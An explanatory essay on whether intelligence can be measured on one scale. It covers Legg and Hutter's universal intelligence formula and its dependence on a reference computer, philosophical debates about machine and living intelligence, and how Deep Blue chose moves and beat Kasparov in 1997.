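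They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to the power −K. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its rewards over all the environments:

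Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Like the Elo formula, this one has no term for what the agent is made of, so it doesn't limit intelligence to living things. It also has no term for how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. François Chollet's later definition, by contrast, makes efficiency in learning central. Legg and Hutter's formula still gives slow learners a lower score, because they miss rewards while learning.

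### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the same one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent has to switch buttons every time to get the reward. The third is chess. A chess specialist gets the full reward at chess and nothing in the other two, while a generalist does fairly well with the buttons and badly at chess.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
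|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Switching buttons | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.1 |

To get the scores, we multiply each reward by its weight and add up the results:

specialist: 0 + 0 + 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001

generalist: 0.6/4 + 0.6/16 + 0.1/1,024 ≈ 0.19

The generalist's score is more than 190 times the specialist's. A real program for chess would be much longer than 10 bits, so chess would have even less weight.

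Legg and Hutter reach the same verdict on Deep Blue, ranking it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, usually repeats the best one and occasionally tries something at random. Learners that remember more or plan further ahead rank higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because the calculation is impossible even in principle.

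A universal score wouldn't need to predict success at other tasks, as an ordinary test score does, because it already includes every task that a computer can simulate. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, even though no set of practical tests can prove that a sequence is random. They think researchers should first find the right definition and then look for better ways to approximate it, whereas people studying temperature worked in the opposite order.

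### The choice of reference computer

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so to measure K we have to choose a reference computer. It can be any machine able to run every program that other computers can run.

Suppose we choose one with the rules of chess built in, as some calculators have a key for square roots. A single bit is now enough to call up chess. Because chess has taken one of the shortest codes, the button games need longer ones, of 5 and 7 bits. The weights become 1/32, 1/128 and 1/2, and the scores are:

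specialist: 0 + 0 + 1/2 = 0.5

generalist: 0.6/32 + 0.6/128 + 0.1/2 ≈ 0.07

The specialist now scores about seven times as much as the generalist, although neither of them has changed.

Changing the computer can greatly change the formula's weights, even though Kolmogorov complexity is known for hardly depending on the computer. Any such computer can run another's programs with a translation program, so the change adds at most the translator's length to the shortest program for something. A few extra bits hardly matter when that program is a billion bits long, but the formula uses the length as an exponent, so each extra bit halves the weight. In the example, chess becomes nine bits shorter and the button games three bits longer, so the weight of chess relative to theirs rises by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096.

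Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference computer could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the computer was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without this restriction the effect has almost no limit.

One of their proofs uses a trap. AIXI, built for some reference computer, takes a particular first action. In the trap environment, that action leads to zero reward forever, and any other action leads to the maximum. Some other reference computer gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Under that weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

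Leike and Hutter also proved that every program, even one that does nothing, is close to the most intelligent agent possible according to some reference computer. Such a computer puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the program would do, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

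The choice of reference computer is arbitrary, and it can change which of two agents is rated more intelligent. The zero point of the Celsius scale is also arbitrary, but switching to Fahrenheit never changes which of two objects is hotter.

### Is there a natural choice?

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the rigged computers in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to define "natural" without making another arbitrary choice. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural computers by studying how easily computers can simulate one another. He hoped this would give a stable set of weights for the computers themselves, but no such set exists.

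Another idea is to accept a computer only if short programs can translate between it and a standard one, in both directions. This leaves open which computer should be the standard, and it may not exclude many rigged computers. If a rigged computer leaves only a thousandth of the weight for ordinary environments, it can still run the standard computer's programs with about 10 extra bits. In the other direction, the translator's length depends partly on the length of the favoured program's description, which can be as short as "do nothing".

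In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness accept that there is no standard computer and consider choosing one to suit a purpose. A very simple computer would favour small abstract problems, like the puzzles in some IQ tests. A more complex one could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that tasks common in the real world would also be common in the test. *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a 2007 survey of such tests, also mentions adjusting the complexity measure to reflect world knowledge.

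*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. Occam's razor is advice about what to believe when several explanations fit the evidence, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more. Weights based on how often tasks occur in the real world would have a clearer justification. But the result would then measure how well an agent suits our world, or the part of it the designers had in mind, and an octopus or a trading program would need different weights.

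Legg and Veness also built a working test. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language with eight symbols and an added instruction for random events. Each program became a small game with rewards between −100 and +100. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so they did not need to calculate the weights. They stopped any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one turn, and reversed the rewards in half of the games so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

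*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes another early test, which compared people with Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, and failed to show that the people were more intelligent. The algorithm did worse as the environments became more complex, so the test measured something, but the researchers assumed that people are more intelligent and concluded that the test had failed. That seems reasonable, although it uses ordinary judgement to check a measure meant to replace it. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would score very highly, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from the senses.

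### Sampling games

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed a more practical test that would draw its environments only from games. Games have scores and endings, and many run quickly. Researchers would write the rules in a game description language, a kind of programming language for games, and sample short descriptions more often than long ones. The complexity of a game would be the length of its description plus the logarithm of its running time, a quantity that a computer can estimate.

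Each agent would have a fixed amount of time. It could practise until it chose to start the real test, and only the results after that would count. Otherwise, an agent that experimented to learn would lose points for its early mistakes.

Most random games would be trivial or impossible, but Schaul and colleagues answer that this wouldn't affect the ranking of agents, because all reasonable agents would win the trivial games and lose the impossible ones. They defend giving simple games extra weight by saying that we would doubt the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who couldn't tie his shoes. They add that complex games are so numerous that together they still matter a good deal.

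*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes nearly the opposite claim about the original formula, that environments of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. There could be up to 2ⁿ programs of n bits, each with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so together the programs of one length can matter much more than any single one. But the total weight is finite, so the share of very long programs must eventually shrink towards zero, at a rate that depends on how the programs are coded.

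A measure based on games still depends on the language used to describe them. The rules of noughts and crosses take two pages in the language of Stanford University's General Game Playing Competition, but only six lines in Ludi, a language for board games. If each extra bit halves a game's weight, noughts and crosses would get a far smaller weight in the first language than in the second. Schaul and colleagues admit that each existing language favours certain types of game, and suggest running several competitions with different languages. An agent that did well in all of them would have a strong claim to be good at games in general. But if the results differed between competitions, the proposal gives no way to decide which to believe.

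### Does intelligence belong to the agent alone?

The formula assumes that intelligence is something an agent has. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, meaning the system would succeed in the right circumstances. A battery, a wire and a socket are together disposed to light a bulb, but none of them can do it alone.

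Barack and Jaegle's main example adapts a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. It involves three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto wants to walk to a museum in Manhattan and makes wrong turns, but the regular grid of streets lets him get there. Notto keeps directions in a notebook, so he finds the museum efficiently. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his car. The differences between them come from the notebook and the streets, so Barack and Jaegle count these as parts of the intelligent system.

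They recognise an objection to this. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant, so why should the streets be part of what is intelligent? They answer that something belongs to the intelligent system only if it is necessary for some kinds of task and not for all. Otto needs to breathe whatever he does, so oxygen doesn't count, but he needs the notebook only for some tasks, so it does. By this rule Otto himself shouldn't count, since he is present for every task. They respond that their question already presupposes an agent, which looks like an admission that the agent has a special role. It seems simpler to say that Otto has different abilities in different places, just as we say that solubility is a property of sugar even though sugar dissolves in water but not in oil.

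Barack and Jaegle have a better case when they compare agents. In their example, Fred is a master toolmaker in the Stone Age, and George pushes buttons in a largely automatic factory in the year 3000. George's tools are far better and he would do better in a modern exam, but a test of the skills Fred needed would favour Fred. Raising both from birth in George's world wouldn't settle which of them is more intelligent, because Fred succeeded partly through qualities that might not help him there, such as a willingness to obey a master for years. Barack and Jaegle conclude that there is no common scale for the intelligence of different agents. They treat getting a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure as one more particular task.

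This conclusion is too strong if it rules out all comparisons between agents. If a beginner took over Fred's workshop and made worse axes with the same tools, the difference would be due to the axe makers. Barack and Jaegle accept comparisons that keep the context and tasks the same, and the formula makes such comparisons. Each value of V describes one agent in one environment, and every agent faces the same set of environments. The remaining disagreement is about how much each environment should count.

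### Strange intelligence and the case for one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They argue that any measure of it involves arbitrary choices, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no uniquely correct way to list or weigh them. Under one model, a system might have an intelligence of 3.56, and under another, about equally plausible, model it might have a very different figure.

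A theorem by Leike and Hutter supports this. If one agent does better than another in some computable environment, there is a different environment where it does worse. We can construct one by finding a point where the two agents would act differently and rewarding the choice of the agent that did worse in the first environment. So any overall ranking of agents has to weight the environments.

In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) tries to avoid both rewards and overall weights. Ng notes that a program that generates pictures may have no clear environment or goal, and defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept after being given some. A system can then be intelligent at one concept, such as a style of drawing, and not at another. But Ng also says that a more general intelligence covers a wider range of concepts. Comparing two ranges requires a way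 to count concepts, which raises a problem similar to choosing overall weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. Image-recognition programs, for example, can be reliable in many conditions, but researchers can make them fail with changes to a picture that people don't notice. Some critics conclude that the programs don't really understand what they classify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these failures to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. People also can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

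They infer that a single strange failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that success at one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system is generally intelligent. The same applies to success at chess, which is also one type of task. This is a good rule for isolated results, but a system that fails at many unrelated tasks can achieve fewer goals, which makes it less generally intelligent by their own definition.

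The best defence of a single scale is to admit that the weights are partly arbitrary and ask how much they matter. The inflation rate depends on how much weight statisticians give to rent and food, but if nearly all prices double, every sensible index will show high inflation. Similarly, we can trust a comparison between two agents if the result is the same under every reasonable set of weights.

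We can check this for the specialist and the generalist. Let s be the share of the total weight that goes to chess. The specialist's average reward is s, and the generalist's is 0.6(1 − s) + 0.1s, so the specialist is ahead only if chess has more than 40 per cent of the weight. Chess had about 0.3 per cent under the original reference computer and about 93 per cent under the one with chess built in. Hardly anyone would defend giving 40 per cent to one board game, so we can say that the generalist is more intelligent without agreeing on the exact weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to accepting this when they write that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

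The weights also matter less when abilities tend to occur together, as they do in people, because different weights then give similar rankings. They matter most when two agents have very different strengths. Barack and Jaegle imagine one agent that scores 1.0 on one test and 0 on another, and a second that scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights they tie, and the slightest change puts one of them ahead, so ranking them on a single scale would only reflect the choice of weights. The same could be true of many comparisons between people and machines with strange intelligence.

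## The claim that only living things can be intelligent

Legg and Hutter's formula scores every agent by the reward it collects. A dog wants its treat, but a program has no use for a reward of 1 unless its designers built it to seek high numbers. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, thinks this difference undermines the attempt to measure intelligence in every kind of system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) On this view, people formed the idea of intelligence by comparing themselves with each other, then applied it to animals and machines, and so separated it from the living bodies that gave it meaning.

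The argument is that intelligence serves goals, and a goal is real only if success or failure matters to whoever is pursuing it. On this view, things matter only to a system that has to keep itself in existence. A machine that doesn't maintain itself therefore has no goals of its own, and any intelligence it displays belongs to the people who made it or use it.

The third step relies on the idea of autopoiesis, or self-making, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in 1972. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing the parts that carry out those processes. A living cell, for example, makes the proteins and membrane it needs to keep making them. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts this with a car factory, which produces cars and not more factories. If a cell stops renewing itself, it dies, so a shortage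 of sugar is bad for the cell itself.

Bruiger calls this dependence on the environment "embodiment". A robot has a body but isn't embodied in this sense, because it doesn't produce itself and its parts can't repair themselves as cells can. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, also deny that having a body is what matters. They see no difference in principle between choosing movements in physical space and choosing actions in a more abstract space, such as language.

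Other writers also take the third step. Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while algorithms get their targets from outside. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) draws the same contrast. Bruiger accepts that an artificial organism would qualify if it maintained itself, but doubts that anyone can build one and warns that it would have a will of its own.

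### Survival as the measure

Bruiger defines intelligence in biological terms as "the ability to survive". By this definition, every living species is intelligent, because it has survived so far. Bruiger admits that this sounds trivial, but a worse problem is that the definition doesn't distinguish a crow from a dandelion. It also implies, wrongly, that a physicist who dies of an infection at 25 was less intelligent than a neighbour who lives to 90. The link between test scores and longevity was worth discovering only because intelligence and survival are different.

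Elsewhere in the paper, Bruiger uses "intelligence" in its more usual sense. Bruiger asks why all species don't evolve bigger brains, and answers that automatic behaviour works well in stable conditions, while general intelligence is useful mainly when conditions change and needs brain tissue that takes a lot of energy to maintain. The hypothesis is sensible, but it treats intelligence as something that some species have more of than others and many do well without.

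We could repair the definition by counting only survival that comes from flexible behaviour, such as learning and planning. Crows would then rank above dandelions. But flexibility alone would then determine how intelligent something is, and we can look for flexibility in things that aren't alive.

### Whose goals, and whose ability?

The word "goal" has two meanings in the argument. Bruiger accepts that a guided missile is "a goal-seeking artifact", since it changes course when its target does, although nothing matters to the missile. Intelligence needs goals in this weak sense, because we can't judge whether behaviour is clever without knowing what would count as success. The claim about self-maintenance concerns goals in a stronger sense, in which the outcome must matter to whatever has the goal. To conclude that only living things can be intelligent, Bruiger needs to show that intelligence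 requires goals in the stronger sense.

Ordinary examples suggest it doesn't. A translator can do brilliant work on a contract that only the client cares about. Bruiger could reply that the translator has a stake in being paid, but two translators who need the money equally can still differ in skill. An oak tree maintains itself for centuries and has a lot at stake in a drought, but it can't solve many problems. Having goals of one's own and being good at reaching goals therefore look like separate properties that people happen to have together.

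A further problem with the last step, that a tool's intelligence is its programmer's, is that a programmer can write a chess program and then lose to it every time. The programmer gave the program its purpose, but its playing strength can't simply be the programmer's own, just as an engineer who builds a crane to lift ten tonnes can't lift that much.

Bruiger is right that a system may score highly because its makers helped it. If programmers type in the answers, the score reflects what they know. This explanation is much weaker if the program finds answers that its programmers didn't know. We have to look at how each program works to tell which happened.

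Bruiger has a better argument about breadth. Solving a problem is a different skill from working out which problems are worth solving, and a machine that had to do the second by itself might need preferences of its own. Broad intelligence would then depend on having a stake in the world, even though the two are different things. This prediction has already failed if Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues are right that some current AI systems are generally intelligent, a 2026 claim that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises.

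### Birds and aircraft

Aircraft are a common example of a successful abstraction. People once saw flight only in animals that flapped their wings, but nobody now says that an airliner only imitates flying. Bruiger agrees that thinking of flight in the abstract made flying machines possible, but argues that birds and aircraft share more than aerodynamics, including an intention to move freely and get from one place to another, a motive that only creatures have.

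That intention explains why people build aircraft, but it isn't part of what flying is. A drone keeps flying if its operator falls asleep, because the air holds it up regardless of what anyone intends.

The comparison still supports machine intelligence less than it seems to. We can be confident that birds and aircraft do the same thing because aerodynamics explains how both stay up. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that explains both brains and programs in this way.

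Bruiger also compares a baseball pitcher with a pitching machine, and warns that using one word for both hides the details. For example, a human pitcher tries to choose a throw the batter won't expect, while a simple machine just throws. The warning is useful, but the difference lies in what the two do. A machine that studied batters would do more of what the pitcher does without being any more alive.

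### The same ability in different materials

The main alternative to Bruiger's view is that intelligence is a functional property, which different materials can realise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the classic argument for this kind of view in 1967, using the example of pain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he was arguing against the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different. If pain were a single physical and chemical state, all these animals would have to share it, and so would any robot or Martian that could possibly feel pain. Putnam thought there was almost certainly no such shared state, and concluded that different physical states can realise the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

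We can say something similar about problem-solving. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam note in *What is intelligent life?* that cuttlefish solve complex problems using neurons in their arms, and that African grey parrots do as well as human children on some measures, despite having much smaller brains.

David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain could be one physical state in people and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next. This rescues a version of the brain-state theory, but it still allows very different bodies to have the same kind of mental state. Jaegwon Kim and John Bickle objected instead that neuroscientists routinely assume the mechanisms they find in one species also exist in others. If that assumption is right, animals may be more alike inside than Putnam supposed.

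All of Putnam's real examples are also animals with nerve cells, while the robots and Martians are imaginary. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats multiple realisability as an empirical question to be settled separately for each property. Water is always H₂O, for example, but memory probably works through different processes in different creatures. Putnam's argument therefore removes one reason for denying that machines could be intelligent, without proving that they could be.

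It doesn't refute Bruiger either. Self-maintenance is a functional property, because it depends on what a system does, and computer scientists have tried to create artificial systems that meet Maturana and Varela's definition. Bruiger and the functionalists can agree that the material doesn't matter in itself, but they disagree about which functions intelligence requires.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

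In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gives a different reason for doubting that a program could have a mind. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Critics reply that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and work outdoors, and still wouldn't understand. He later adapted the argument to chess.

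Searle accuses his opponents of confusing simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so he sees no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. But he doesn't think that only living things could have minds. He considers the brain a kind of machine, and says that a different chemistry might also produce thought, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis.

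But some simulations do produce the thing they simulate. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator and we enter 17 × 23, it does the multiplication and displays 391, just as the calculator would.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to tell the two kinds of case apart. He calls a property an organisational invariant if a system always keeps it when its parts are replaced but the pattern of causes and effects between them stays the same. Digestion isn't an organisational invariant, because a stomach rebuilt from metal parts would eventually stop breaking down food. Being a hurricane isn't one either, since a hurricane has to involve air. Adding is one, which is why both gears and transistors can do it.

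Chalmers argues that most mental properties would also survive if we replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that responded to signals in the same way. The person would behave and learn as before. Because this argument is about a detailed copy of a brain, it shows at most that some possible program would have a mind, not that a chess program has one.

Temperature fails Chalmers's test because a computer can't heat a room by simulating a fire. This complicates the comparison between temperature and intelligence, since a property can apply to many kinds of thing even if a simulation can't produce it.

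An artificial heart pumps blood, but a simulated heart pumps nothing. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, thinks the mind may be like the heart in this way. We easily notice the difference with hearts, but he thinks we miss it with minds because only the thinker can observe the thinking. He separates what people can do from what it feels like to be them. If a robot could do everything a person can do for a whole lifetime, he would accept it as a full explanation of human abilities, although it would need real sensors and moving parts as well as a program. He denies that this would settle whether the robot felt anything.

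Whether a simulation of intelligence is itself intelligent depends on what we mean by intelligence. If we mean the capacity to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems, a simulation can have it, because a simulated solution to a problem is a solution. Even Searle says that his adding machine has "calculating capacities", though he denies that it has intentionality, meaning states that are about something. If intelligence also requires understanding in Searle's sense or feeling in Harnad's, a test score can't establish whether a system is intelligent, because both philosophers describe systems that could get perfect scores while lacking that quality.

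The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar distinction using diamonds. A fake diamond, such as a piece of cut glass, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a factory, but it is a real diamond because it has the same carbon structure as a natural one. Haugeland argued that machine intelligence could likewise be made by people and still be genuine.

Chemists can tell synthetic diamonds from fakes because they know what a diamond is made of. If intelligence is a functional property, we would have to check what the system can do instead. Glass may look like diamond, but it scratches much more easily. Similarly, a machine that has memorised the answers may do well on a familiar test and fail when the questions change. Its intelligence would be fake, while a machine that could handle the new questions would have a much better claim to synthetic intelligence.

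### A program needs a machine to run it

People who hold a functional view often talk as if intelligence belonged to software, and the hardware hardly mattered. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that this is a mistake, because a program does nothing until a machine interprets it. Bennett writes a system's success as

f₃(f₂(f₁))

where f₁ is the program, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which determines whether the behaviour succeeds. A claim about f₁ alone has no definite meaning, because changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result.

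Suppose a robot has to drive to a lamp. Its program sends a 1 when the lamp is on the left and a 0 when it is on the right, and the motors turn the robot left for a 1 and right for a 0. The robot reaches the lamp every time. If someone swaps the wires to the motors, the robot turns away from the lamp every time, although the program hasn't changed.

Bennett calls the belief in intelligent software "computational dualism", after René Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. The main evidence against this belief is Leike and Hutter's proof that the choice of reference computer, which Bennett labels f₂, can make almost any agent look intelligent or stupid.

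Bennett is right that a score belongs to a whole system, but the system doesn't have to be alive. A computer running a program is a physical object, and we can test it as one. Some programs also depend on their hardware less than others. If the wires to the motors were swapped, a program that could learn would detect that the lamp kept getting further away and reverse its signals. That would be some evidence of a general ability, even though the program would still fail if the motors didn't respond at all.

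Bennett measures what the whole system can do. In Bennett (2025), *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some others. This avoids deciding how much each task should count, but it often can't rank two systems. A chess specialist and a generalist that loses at chess can't be ranked, for example, because each can do something the other can't. Bennett also refuses to separate intelligence from goals, arguing that having a particular body already implies some goals. Bruiger's position is similar, but it also requires that the system maintain itself.

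Bennett also replaces Occam's razor with a preference for "weak" rules, which are no more specific than they need to be. If buses have left at 9:05, 10:05 and 11:05, the rule "a bus leaves at five past every hour" is weaker than "buses leave only at those three times", because it allows more possibilities. In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule instead of the simplest improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks are equally likely. This is another choice of weights, and an odd one, because some tasks are much more common than others.

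### Intelligence as a human way of seeing

Desmond and Haslam doubt there is a single property to measure. They call intelligence "a hominin-shaped heuristic", meaning a rule of thumb that evolved in humans and our extinct relatives for recognising useful qualities in other people. For example, those who noticed how their neighbours survived leopards were more likely to survive them too.

They think surprise sets off this reaction. *Portia* spiders can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight, which seems intelligent because we don't expect it of a spider. We are impressed when a ground squirrel chews a shed rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur to disguise its scent, but not when the same squirrel freezes in front of a car, although both are fixed habits that usually protect it from predators.

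Bruiger points out that every living species has succeeded in surviving, and infers that all living things are intelligent. Desmond and Haslam start from the same fact but infer that most living things succeed without relying on intelligence. Their inference is more natural, since grasses have spread over much of the world without planning anything.

Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but visible only to someone standing at the right angle to the sun and the rain. This is a weaker objection to measuring intelligence than they suggest. Two people standing together see much the same rainbow, a camera can photograph it, and we can use optics to work out where to stand. They also accept that the spiders were planning routes long before anyone was surprised by it, so the ability doesn't depend on us. Feeling warmth is also a human way of sensing the world, yet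 studying it eventually led to thermometers.

Defenders of this claim are more convincing when they argue that we wrongly expect abilities found together in humans to be found together elsewhere. If someone speaks to us in complex sentences, we can assume they can also plan dinner, because language is a sign of a human being and humans are good at planning. But a sea otter that uses tools may not be able to count, although people who are skilled with tools usually can. It is just as easy to assume wrongly that a chess program has the other abilities of a person who plays chess well.

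Desmond and Haslam use surprise to explain why people stopped treating chess as a mark of intelligence once computers could beat grandmasters. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this tendency: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." If we change our minds only because we are no longer surprised, we are being unfair to the machine. But we may also have learned how the machine chooses its moves, which is a good reason to change our minds if the method would be useless for anything except chess.

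## Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov

Forty years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, chess looked like an excellent test of machine intelligence. In 1957, the AI researcher Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. A year later, he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect.

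People had a good reason to think chess was special. *When Moore's Law Killed Chess* (Lowry, 2021) recounts a calculation by the mathematician Claude Shannon, who set out the principles of computer chess in 1950. White's move and Black's reply can be played in about 1,000 ways, so a game with 40 such pairs can be played in about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, ways. A computer that checked 200 million games every second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years to check them all.

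A good player therefore has to ignore almost every possibility, and people seemed to do this through insight. According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), Adriaan de Groot found in 1938 that grandmasters went straight to the best possibilities and didn't analyse more of them than the players just below them. If a machine could play well only by doing the same, its builders would have to discover how people decide what deserves attention, and this might help with many problems besides chess.

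Shannon described two kinds of chess program. A Type A program looks at every continuation up to a certain depth, while a Type B program uses rules of thumb to pick a few promising ones. He thought Type A was too slow to be practical. The hopes of 1958 depended on his being right, because a machine could become champion through fast Type A search without explaining human insight. In 1989 Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible.

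### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue was mostly a Type A machine. Its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, describe a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 special chess chips. Together, the 480 chips examined an average of 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in the three minutes a player has for a typical move.

Even 36 billion positions are far too few to reach the end of most games. Deep Blue therefore had to stop partway and estimate who was ahead, using a scoring function that turned each position into a number. Hoekenga reports that the function used up to 8,000 features. An extra queen raised the score a great deal. A rook added a small bonus for controlling a column of the board, but less if an enemy pawn blocked the column, and less still if another piece defended that pawn. The IBM team set most of these values by hand, with advice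 from grandmasters, and adjusted them after practice games.

The scores then had to be turned into a choice of move. Suppose Deep Blue has three possible moves, its opponent has three replies to each, and higher scores are better for Deep Blue:

| Deep Blue's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | not examined | not examined | 2 at most |
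| C | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

A sensible opponent will choose the reply that is worst for Deep Blue, so move A guarantees only 3. The first reply to move B gives 2. The opponent could choose that reply even if the others were worth 100, so B can't be better than A. The program doesn't need to examine B further. Every reply to C gives more than 3, so the program has to check them all. The lowest is 4, so Deep Blue plays C.

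The rule of assuming the opponent's best reply is called minimax, and the shortcut with move B is called alpha-beta pruning. In this example, the shortcut saves only two positions out of nine, but the savings grow quickly with depth. With 35 legal moves at each turn, three moves by each side lead to about 1.8 billion positions (35⁶). A program that always examined the best moves first could get the same answer from about 86,000 (2 × 35³). No program can order moves perfectly, but Deep Blue's chips improved the order by trying captures first.

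Deep Blue also had two stores of ready-made knowledge. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, emphasizing those likely to come up against Kasparov. For the end of the game, it had tables covering all positions with five or fewer pieces, though none of the games against Kasparov got that far.

Simon lived to see the match, and he and Toshinori Munakata argued that speed was only part of the explanation. Their half of Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997) points out that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since it lost to Kasparov the year before. After pruning, the program still had to follow about four or five continuations from each position. If the number is 4.5, doubling the speed adds

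log 2 / log 4.5 ≈ 0.46

of a move to the depth of the search. Yet grandmasters noticed a great improvement, especially in how Deep Blue adapted to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata therefore gave most of the credit to better chess knowledge, such as valuing a bishop more highly with some arrangements of pawns than with others. They inferred this from the way Deep Blue played, and they didn't test the old and new knowledge at the same speed. But if they are right, Deep Blue was more than a fast calculator, and it owed much of its strength to the people who taught the team about chess.

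### The match

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in 1996. Most experts expected him to win the rematch in New York in May 1997. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the rematch, gives his rating as 2820, his highest up to then.

Kasparov won the first game. In the second, he offered a pawn as bait, because chess programs usually took any piece they could capture. Deep Blue didn't take it. Kasparov later resigned, and the next day people who had followed the game online showed that he could have forced a draw. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, he tried an opening he hadn't used since 1982, played a move too early and resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½.

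Kasparov suspected that a person had helped the machine in the second game. IBM refused to show him the program's records during the match but gave him printouts afterwards. Nobody has found good evidence of cheating. Saletan (1997), a journalist at *Slate*, described a printout showing why the program chose one surprisingly subtle pawn move. It had looked further ahead and found that the move led to better positions than a more obvious queen attack.

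Six games can't establish which player was stronger. If Kasparov had drawn the second game and nothing else had changed, the match would have ended 3–3. IBM's team had also studied years of his games, while he knew little about the new version of Deep Blue. But the match showed that a machine could compete with the best human player, which was enough to test the expectation of 1958.

### Does the method matter?

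Critics gave three main reasons for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent: it didn't play as people do, it didn't know it was playing, and it couldn't do anything else. These objections are independent, though people often treat them as one. For example, a program could copy a grandmaster's way of thinking exactly and still be useless for anything but chess.

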